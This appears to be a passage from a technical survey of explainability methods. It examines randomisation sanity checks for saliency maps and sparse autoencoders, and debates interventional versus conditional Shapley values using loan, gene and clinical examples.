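These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They rely on example maps that people judge by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned about, but it is easier to see whether a map covers the baboon than to spot a subtle change in an outline. The experiments don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on other tasks. Yang and Kim found that it outlined a pasted dog whether or not the dog mattered to the network.

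The espresso result is little help to someone debugging an ordinary photograph classifier, because on ordinary photographs the method still gives much the same map for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the test gives no reason to choose between the gradient and guided backpropagation, because both pass when researchers apply it carefully. They don't dispute that a method that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it.

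### Noise gets the best score

Another objection is to using the weight test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with a test that changes the image. They replaced the patches of a photograph that each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but worse on the weight test.

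One reason lies in how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index, multiplies a term for the maps' average values by this term for their pattern:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

$\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01. If a method's maps from before and after randomisation have a covariance of 0.5, the method scores about 0.50. A method that outputs new random noise each time has an expected covariance of 0 and scores about 0.005, which counts as a better result. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so the gradient's good score on the weight test may be partly due to its noisiness.

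Explanations can also survive because randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found this in LRP maps of a network whose upper layers they had randomised. The lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent.

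Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random neuron receives signals from two equally large groups, one at least ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of making a larger positive contribution than the strong one.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores after Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful explanation should have changed little. A method could have done better on the test only by becoming less accurate.

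Several members of this team had helped develop LRP, one of the methods they defend, but anyone can use the formula to check their point about noise. Their argument about the lower layers applies only while some layers keep their trained weights, so it can't explain why the bone X-ray maps looked the same after every layer had been randomised.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour, and that the explanation should change with it. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest two repairs: ignoring features that the lower layers don't respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both repairs depend on the architecture, so the test would lose its main advantage, which is that it works on any network.

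Researchers still use the original version of the randomisation test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer (2025)*, which presents a method for explaining the distance a network places between two items, reports rank correlations for maps that compare a bee with a fly. When the researchers shuffled weights cumulatively from the top down, the correlations stayed between −0.24 and 0.28, but shuffling only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92. The correlation alone can't show whether that layer matters little to the output or the method misses its effect.

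Other tests check for the opposite fault, where the explanation changes although the model's behaviour does not. The review *Unifying VXAI (2025)* describes one in which researchers shift the input but keep the model's behaviour the same. A method that responds to irrelevant details could pass the weight test and fail this one.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing the weight test proves that the map depends on the weights, but not that the dependence is sensible. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the weights, output the noise as a saliency map, and pass at every layer.

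Failing the randomisation test proves that the maps could not have distinguished those two networks on those images. As Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, it doesn't prove that the method is insensitive to weights in general, because the network's architecture may be enough to produce plausible maps for some tasks. Covering parts of the image can help decide between these possibilities. If covering a bird's wing lowers the trained network's score but not the random network's, a faithful method should give the wing more weight for the trained network. If both scores respond the same way, similar maps may be correct.

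### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, whose internal activity they often try to explain with sparse autoencoders. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one isn't very informative.

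A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector. The entries of *z* are called latents, and *σ* sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* so that $\hat{x}$ is close to *x*. If a latent is active mainly on legal citations, researchers may treat it as the model's feature for legal citations.

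An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use another language model to label them. The labelling model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description, such as "names of European capitals". A model then reads the description and new passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The latent's score measures how good these judgements are, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

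In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on what a model has learned. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each version of a model they trained new autoencoders, typically with 64 times as many latents as there were numbers in the activation vector and with 32 latents active at a time. They then scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder.

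The versions differ in their embeddings, which turn each token into its first vector, and in their other weights. The last two columns summarise the results for the largest model.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Description scores | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Partly re-randomised | Trained | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
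| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
| Before training | Initial random values | Initial random values | Similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | New noise at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance | High throughout |

Heap and colleagues drew new weights for the two re-randomised versions, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The random versions' scores overlapped with the trained model's in the largest Pythia but were relatively low in the smallest. Measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activation vectors were also broadly similar.

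The noise control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give every description a good score. The control kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so "Paris" had no consistent representation. Descriptions then scored little better than chance. Good scores seem to require a consistent relation between tokens and vectors, which a random network provides without any training.

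One measure did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most strongly, and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on "Paris", "Rome", "Madrid" and "Vienna" has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features, but in the random models it tended to stay low because latents responded to one or a few tokens.

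A latent can have high entropy without being abstract. In the noise control, latents were active on arbitrary tokens, so their entropy was high and their descriptions were useless. High entropy is better evidence of abstraction when the latent's description also scores well.

### The text or the random network

One possible interpretation of the overlapping scores is that the autoencoder describes the text, as an edge filter describes a picture. A latent for "Paris" indicates that "Paris" occurs in the text, which a word list could do without a language model.

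The autoencoder may instead faithfully describe the little that a random network computes. A random network still carries information about each token from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues support this interpretation with a simple calculation. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse combination *z* of many features, so that *x* = *Dz* plus noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus transformed noise, which is the same sparse combination with new feature directions. In their experiments with artificial data, a small random network also seemed to make its inputs sparser, even when the inputs were plain Gaussian noise. They leave open which mechanism explains the results in language models.

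The entropy results favour the second interpretation, at least as a description of the autoencoder. Its features changed with the model, as a model-specific explanation should, from single-token features in random networks to more varied ones in trained networks. The average score did not change. Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same picture, whereas Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 latents, and two completely different sets of latents can have the same average.

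The interpretations are also compatible for a random network, because an accurate account of what it computes would mostly describe which tokens went in. The paper's titles reflect this ambiguity. An earlier version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title criticises the metrics.

On either interpretation, someone who finds a high-scoring "Paris" latent in a trained model can't conclude that training created it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models. They cite earlier studies in which scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and in which autoencoders found more structure in trained chess models. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network.

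### Different features from the same model

Comparing the latents directly, instead of their average scores, would be a stronger test. But it needs a baseline, because latents can differ even when the model and the data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They matched each latent in one with a unique counterpart in the other and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

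Autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger language model for which the autoencoders were also larger. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. Some of these latents still had good descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its nearest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Older autoencoders with a different sparsity rule shared more latents. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it.

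If autoencoders for a trained and a random Pythia shared 40% of their latents, that would mean little, because two autoencoders trained on the same trained model with different seeds might share only 42%. The lists of features from two seeds can both be useful ways to divide up the same activity, just as two reference inputs can give two correct attributions, but there is little reason to think either is the complete list of features the model uses.

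### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

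The soft-frozen autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. In the main comparison, they scored 0.87 for automated descriptions, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts in text with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing latents to change one fact without disturbing others.

A soft-frozen direction is only partly random. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start equals 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can change freely. The completely frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on some tests. In one design, they accounted for about 60% of the variation in activation vectors, compared with 85% for the ordinary autoencoder.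 With fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. At one setting, however, the same version matched the ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70.

That last result suggests that size alone can produce a good detection score, because among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. The language model was still trained, and its activity contained whatever it had learned, so the result doesn't show that the features describe only the text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics and suggest that new autoencoders should at least outperform the frozen versions.

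An autoencoder can reproduce activity well without finding the features that generated it. In another test, on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

An untrained autoencoder gives another random baseline. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, saved autoencoders at many points during training and scored each one with a standard set of metrics. Two of the metrics remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. When many latents were removed, scores on both metrics fell as training went on. If these scores measured quality accurately, training would have made the autoencoders worse.

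In Chanin's tests, the automated description score varied by only about 0.5% of its average across five runs on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check whether some other metrics measured the right thing by using artificial data in which the true features were known, but not the description score, because the artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe in words.

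## A loan model and a search for genes

Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on two tasks, one for a loan applicant and one for a biologist. Each version did better on one of the tasks.

### Two ways to fill in an unknown feature

The two versions differ in what they substitute for an unknown feature when calculating *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. If an applicant's income is unknown, both average the model's output over many possible incomes, but not the same ones. The interventional rule is

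$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

and the conditional rule is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Here *x* is the case to be explained and *X* is a case drawn at random from the data. The *do* operator, which comes from causal inference, means setting the features in *S* to their values in *x* and leaving the other features as they were in the random case. Under the interventional rule, the program copies the known values into other people's records. Under the conditional rule, it uses only the records of people who already have those values, or a statistical estimate of what such records would contain. The interventional rule can therefore combine a known age of 20 with 30 years of employment, but the conditional rule can't.

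Suppose two features each have a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Model A returns the first feature, $x_1$, and ignores the second. Model B returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. The input is (1, 1), so both models return 1. For model A, the two rules give:

| Known features | Interventional *v* | Conditional *v* |
|---|---|---|
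| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules disagree only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. Someone with a high $x_2$ probably has a high $x_1$ too, and the conditional rule uses this. Under the interventional rule, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.6. The feature $x_2$ adds 0.8 if first and 0 if second, for an average of 0.4.

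Model B's values are reversed, with interventional values of (0, 1) and conditional values of (0.4, 0.6). For any correlation *ρ*, the conditional values are (1 − *ρ*/2, *ρ*/2) for model A and (*ρ*/2, 1 − *ρ*/2) for model B. Both pairs approach (0.5, 0.5) as the correlation approaches 1, so the two models' conditional explanations become indistinguishable.

However, the models also become harder to tell apart by their outputs. The difference between their outputs has a standard deviation of 0.63 when the correlation is 0.8 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. At a correlation of 1, they differ only on cases that never occur. Much of the dispute is about whether two such models should get the same explanation.

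### Credit for a feature the model never used

Chen and colleagues showed the difference on records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then included body mass index in the explanation. Its interventional value was zero for everyone, but its conditional values were nonzero because it correlates with features the model used.

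Adding body mass index to the explanation also reduced the importance of the other features. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output, so the credit given to body mass index was taken from the other features. A conditional explanation can therefore change when an analyst lists one more feature, even if the model and the person stay the same.

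After a lender removes a sensitive feature from its model, the model may still rely on it indirectly through correlated features. Chen and colleagues say that conditional values can reveal this connection, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis could too. But a reader who doesn't know which rule the analyst used may wrongly conclude that the mortality model used people's body mass index.

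### The loan applicants

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether an applicant would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

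But the algebra guarantees this result. A logistic regression's log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional value is weight × (value − mean), as for any linear model. Setting that feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly this amount. The interventional ranking therefore orders the features by the quantity the test measures, so no other order can do better.

Adding a third feature to the earlier example shows what goes wrong with the other order. Suppose the risk score is $x_1 + 0.3x_3$, with $x_3$ independent of the other two features, and the applicant's values are all 1. The interventional values are (1, 0, 0.3), so the applicant changes $x_1$ and then $x_3$, and the score falls by 1.3. The conditional values are (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), so the applicant changes $x_1$ and then $x_2$, which the score doesn't use, and the score falls by only 1. The experiment shows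 that the difference is large on real loan data, but it could never have favoured the conditional rule.

It also measures changes that applicants can't make. They can't set their age to the average, and someone who pays off a debt may also change several other entries on the form. As a partial remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference person who has the same values for everything the applicant can't change. Those features then get no credit, but the explanation still doesn't predict how the other entries would change together.

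### Forty genes among a thousand

The biological task used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Nobody knows all the genes that determine the response to a real drug, so Chen and colleagues simulated a response. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, summed their activity and added random noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model whose training penalises the total size of the weights, which leaves many of them at zero.

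Ranking the genes by average conditional value recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking them by interventional value, though both rankings did better than chance. This is probably because a Lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group, and it can select the wrong one. If $x_2$ is the gene that matters but the Lasso selects model A, the interventional values are (1, 0), and the right gene falls to the bottom of the list with hundreds of irrelevant ones. With conditional values of (0.6, 0.4), the right gene ranks second to the wrong one, and a laboratory that tests the top few will still find it.

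The simulation made the search easier than a real one. Every gene that mattered was in the dataset, the effects were additive, and the response did not affect the genes. In a real study, the gene that matters might be missing from the data, and conditional values would then spread its credit among genes that are merely correlated with it. The experiment shows that the conditional rule can compensate for a Lasso's arbitrary choices, but not how often it would lead biologists to the right gene.

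Chen and colleagues also found a simpler way to get much the same benefit. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net and used interventional values. The two models penalise the weights $\beta_i$ differently:

$$\text{Lasso: } \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i| \qquad\qquad \text{Elastic Net: } \lambda_1\sum_i|\beta_i|+\lambda_2\sum_i\beta_i^2$$

Suppose two genes are near-copies and a model must give them a total weight of 1. The absolute weights add up to 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so splitting the weight has little benefit in a Lasso. The squared weights add up to 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so an Elastic Net favors splitting it. The interventional values of a model with weights (0.5, 0.5) are (0.5, 0.5) for an input of (1, 1).

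Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, but estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, even with a method that Chen and colleagues designed to be fast for linear models. The conditional rule needs an estimate of how the unknown features behave for each possible set of known ones, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution and used only a sample of the sets. Their simulations showed that the estimates converge more slowly when correlations are strong, which is when the choice of rule matters most.

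The Elastic Net result weakens the argument that the biologist needs the conditional rule. The biologist needed an explanation that shares credit among correlated genes, and could get one by choosing a different model and explaining it faithfully.

### Why an unused feature should get zero

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional rule with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Characteristics such as age, income and debt may cause one another or share an unrecorded cause, but an analyst needs to know only that the inputs cause the program's output. The analyst can find out what one input does by changing it and leaving the others alone, which breaks any correlation between that input and the others.

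Sundararajan and Najmi state the resulting requirement as an axiom called Dummy. If changing a feature never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features, that feature's attribution must be zero. A Shapley value can break this axiom, even though one of the fairness conditions behind it sounds the same, because the fairness condition applies to *v* and the axiom applies to *f*. In the example, $x_2$ makes no difference to model A, but learning it raises the conditional *v* from 0 to 0.8.

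Sundararajan and Najmi give a practical reason for the axiom. Suppose a fairness rule forbids a model from using a certain feature, and the developers comply. A reviewer who sees a large conditional value for that feature may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

They also show that conditional values can fail when an analyst computes them directly from the records. If no other patient has exactly the same body mass index, or exactly the same blood pressure, and so on for each feature, then knowing any one feature narrows the data down to a single record. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. They report that a tiny amount of noise produced this result in their diabetes data. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have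 to be.

The estimation problem may have technical solutions, but the causal argument is stronger. An explanation of a program should help someone predict what it would return for a different input, and a score of 0.4 for a feature the program ignores doesn't help them do that.

The reply is that a model's formula can mislead too. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that when features constrain one another, many formulas give the same outputs on all realistic inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a developer can write the same model as $x_1$, as $x_2$ or as their average. The interventional values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. Someone who cares only about how the system treats real cases has no reason to prefer the explanation of one formula over another.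 A defender of the interventional rule can answer that the constraints don't always hold. If an applicant mistypes one of the two entries, or the population changes, the three versions will make different decisions.

### Inputs that never occur

Frye and colleagues also object that the interventional rule runs the model on inputs unlike its training data. To explain how a network classified a handwritten digit, the rule keeps some pixels and fills in the others from a different digit, producing a jumble of strokes. The network was not trained on such jumbles, so its outputs for them could be almost anything. These outputs still enter the average and affect the explanation of an ordinary digit.

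In tables of numbers, the mismatched inputs can be logically impossible. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. An explanation program that treats the third feature as unknown will try combinations such as 2, 3 and −1, although 2 times 3 is 6. They also describe how a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones the program feeds it. The resulting explanation will make the model look fair.

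Frye and colleagues produced a similar result with a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the network further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value for sex dropped to zero. The conditional values were similar for the two versions. Other features can reveal a person's sex, so a network can make almost the same predictions without using the entry for sex.

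The experiment shows that a zero score for a sensitive feature is no evidence that the model treats groups alike, but Frye and colleagues' claim that the interventional explanation hides a dependence is more debatable. The second network did ignore the entry for sex, and changing that entry on the form would have confirmed this. Conditional values, however, don't distinguish a network that someone altered to conceal discrimination from one that uses working hours for good reasons and never infers anyone's sex. Sundararajan and Najmi's reviewer and Frye and colleagues' auditor are worried about opposite mistakes in reading the same kind of score.

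Frye and colleagues also tested both rules on artificial data. Each case had 20 features. In a normal case, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value. A program called an isolation forest detected every outlier. Frye and colleagues considered an explanation correct if it gave the five highest scores to the first five features. The interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixes features from different cases, so its averages included many outliers that the mixing had created.

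This is a problem for anyone who wants to know why a case is unusual. It is weaker evidence that the interventional values misdescribe the forest, because the reference answer comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data. The forest could be perfectly accurate on the data and still rely more on the seventh feature than on the second.

### What conditional values describe

Conditional values still depend on the model, since models A and B got different ones. They become a description of the data only if the model is good. Frye and colleagues show this for a classifier that predicts the true probability of label *y* for every input. Averaging its outputs over the realistic values of the unknown features gives

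$$v(S)=p(y\mid x_S)$$

which is the probability of the label given the known features. The classifier has dropped out of the formula.

They checked this on survey data by predicting whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on every possible subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single forest that used all ten features. The formula doesn't guarantee this agreement for a poor model, whose conditional values will mix the model's mistakes with the correlations in the data.

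### Doubts about both rules

Kumar and colleagues accept the main objection to each rule and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Their most telling argument against conditional values concerns duplicate features. Suppose a model returns 1 only if two independent yes-or-no features, *a* and *b*, are both yes, and each is yes half the time. If both are yes, the output is 1 and the average is 1/4, and each feature gets 3/8 of the remaining 3/4. Now suppose someone adds a column *c* that always equals *b*:

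| Features in the explanation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 3/8 | 3/8 | – | 3/4 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |

Together, *b* and *c* get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that *b* had before, and *a* gains the difference. Copying a column has made an unrelated feature look more important. If *b* is a sensitive feature and *c* an innocent-looking proxy, two auditors who list different columns will report different numbers for the same system.

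*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), an earlier paper by Frye and two other colleagues, avoids this by using causal knowledge. It averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If *b* causes *c*, *b* always comes first and the copy gets nothing. In the two-feature example, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, model B's conditional values change from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2), because knowing $x_1$ already gives an expected output of 0.8. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they become (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. The method does make its dependence on assumptions visible, but few analysts of loan or gene data could say with confidence which features come first in the causal order.

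*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises another doubt, unrelated to correlation. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output. In (1 OR 0), the 1 alone guarantees the result, so the 0 is irrelevant. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the 1 and −1/8 for the 0. The paper proves that in other yes-or-no functions, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one. Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what the reader wants from a score. Before the other input is known, the 0 lowers the chance of a positive result, and its score of −1/8 reflects this. But a reader who takes a large score to mean that the output depended on the feature can be wrong.

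### Does the purpose decide?

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better in general. They recommend interventional values for being "true to the model" and conditional values for being "true to the data". They seem right that neither rule is better in general, but their advice on when to use each is less reliable. The loan result follows from the metric, and an alternative approach to the gene search uses the interventional rule. Both experiments also used linear models, for which unrealistic inputs do no harm because each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. The experiments therefore did not test the most serious objection to the interventional rule, which is that its values can depend on how a neural network behaves on inputs that never occur.

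The pairing also breaks down in other cases. Frye and colleagues mention disease severity, treatment and death as an example of features that pull in different directions. Suppose a model correctly predicts these risks of death:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 20% | 10% |
| Severe illness | 60% | 50% |

Half of the patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, so the average risk is 35%. A treated patient who is severely ill has a risk of 50%, 15 percentage points above average. The interventional values are +20 for severity and −5 for treatment. The conditional values are +12.5 and +2.5.

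Both answers correctly describe something. Treated patients do die more often than untreated ones (42% compared with 28%), because doctors mostly treat people who are very ill. A hospital can use the conditional values to learn which patients' records indicate danger, but a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs the negative value. Yet the doctor's question is about the world, and for such questions Chen and colleagues would recommend being true to the data.

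The interventional rule gives the doctor the right sign only because this model includes severity. If nobody had recorded severity, a model that used treatment alone would predict 42% for treated patients and 28% for the rest, and both rules would give treatment +7. Neither rule turns a prediction model into evidence about what treatment does. Unlike the doctor, the auditor with the census network is asking about one particular model, but the interventional score doesn't show what she most needs to know, that the network's decisions have hardly changed.

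The analyst has to know the reader's specific question, as well as whether the reader cares about the model or the data. The interventional rule suits questions about editing one entry on a form, while the conditional rule suits questions about what a feature reveals. With either rule, the analyst also needs causal knowledge to answer a question about the effect of acting on the world.

### Explanations from the data distribution

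Some recent work avoids filling in unknown features altogether. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose a definition under which an attribution is valid only if it comes from unmodified data. This rules out LIME's altered copies and the usual ways of estimating Shapley values. Their own method, DFAX, runs the classifier once on each case in the dataset and then works only with the resulting labels. The score for feature *s* is

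$$I(x^*,s)=p^s(x^*\mid \text{same label})-p^s(x^*\mid \text{other labels})$$

where $p^s$ is the density of the feature, meaning how common values near this one are. A patient's temperature of 39 °C gets a high score if such temperatures are common among patients whom the classifier labelled "flu" and rare among the others.

Suppose model A labels a case positive if $x_1$ is above zero, and model B does the same with $x_2$. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8 and the input is (1, 1), the DFAX scores computed from exact densities are about (0.48, 0.40) for model A and (0.40, 0.48) for model B. Like conditional Shapley values, these scores give the feature the model doesn't use a large share of the credit. The only information DFAX uses about a classifier is the labels it assigns to the dataset, so two classifiers that assign the same label to every case in it get identical explanations,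 even if they compute those labels differently.

Li and Ting note that an analyst can replace the classifier's labels with the true ones, and DFAX will then explain the classes in the data without any classifier. This makes the analyst's question unusually clear, because the formula stays the same and the labels determine whether the explanation is about the model or the data. The drawback is that DFAX considers one feature at a time. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features are each yes half the time, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is yes. Each feature is then equally common under both labels, so both get zero, although the label depends entirely on them.

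Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets. For the deletion score, they replaced the features with random values, starting with the most important, and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original label. For the insertion score, they restored the features in the same order. The table gives the averages for the better version of DFAX and some of the other methods. DLIME is a variant of LIME that uses real neighbouring cases.

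| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| SHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 0.57 | 0.58 |

These scores measure how well a method finds the features that change the classifier's output, as the loan test did, but a method based on the data won easily. The interventional rule's guaranteed advantage on the loan data depended on using a linear model and replacing features with their averages, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to other classifiers and random replacements.

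It is less clear whether DFAX won because it respects the data distribution. Two of the methods that satisfy Li and Ting's definition, SLISE and MAPLE, did worse on both averages than LINEX, which violates it. The test also feeds the classifier unnatural inputs. Li and Ting say this is acceptable because they change inputs only to evaluate finished explanations. But they also argue that a classifier's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant for most practical purposes. If so, it is odd to use that behaviour as evidence for preferring one explanation to another.

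In one demonstration, they trained a classifier to identify the type of tissue in samples from breast tumours. For each sample, they kept the half of the 314 genes that DFAX scored highest and replaced the rest with random values. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 95.6% of the samples, compared with 79.5% when they used DLIME to choose the genes. This helps show which genes the classifier relies on, but a biologist would still have to find out whether those genes matter to the tissue.

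### Relaxing the zero rule and splitting the score

One can reject the axiom about unused features without accepting the conditional rule. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the axiom is too restrictive for a different reason. They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, any method that satisfies it and two other common axioms must give roughly the gradient times the difference between the input and a reference, with larger deviations possible for more strongly curved models. They keep only the axiom that the attributions of a sum of models should add up, and build attributions from models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it.

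For two features between 0 and 1, one version of their method scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the other varies evenly over its range. For model A, the score of $x_1$ is its own value and the score of $x_2$ is always 0.5. That 0.5 is the model's average output, and subtracting it would make the score of $x_2$ zero. It doesn't come from correlation, which the method ignores. A non-zero score for an unused feature can therefore come from how a method sets its zero point as well as from the data.

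*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) compromises between the two rules by multiplying the model's output by the density of the input, so unrealistic inputs have little effect on the scores. A feature must get zero only if it affects neither the model's output nor the density. In the example, $x_2$ affects how likely the input is, so it can get credit even for model A. But the scores add up to a change in the product of output and density, so a loan applicant couldn't read them as points of risk.

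A reader who wants to keep the two influences apart can subtract one kind of Shapley value from the other. For model A,

$$\underbrace{(0.6,\;0.4)}_{\text{conditional}}=\underbrace{(1,\;0)}_{\text{interventional}}+\underbrace{(-0.4,\;0.4)}_{\text{due to correlation}}$$

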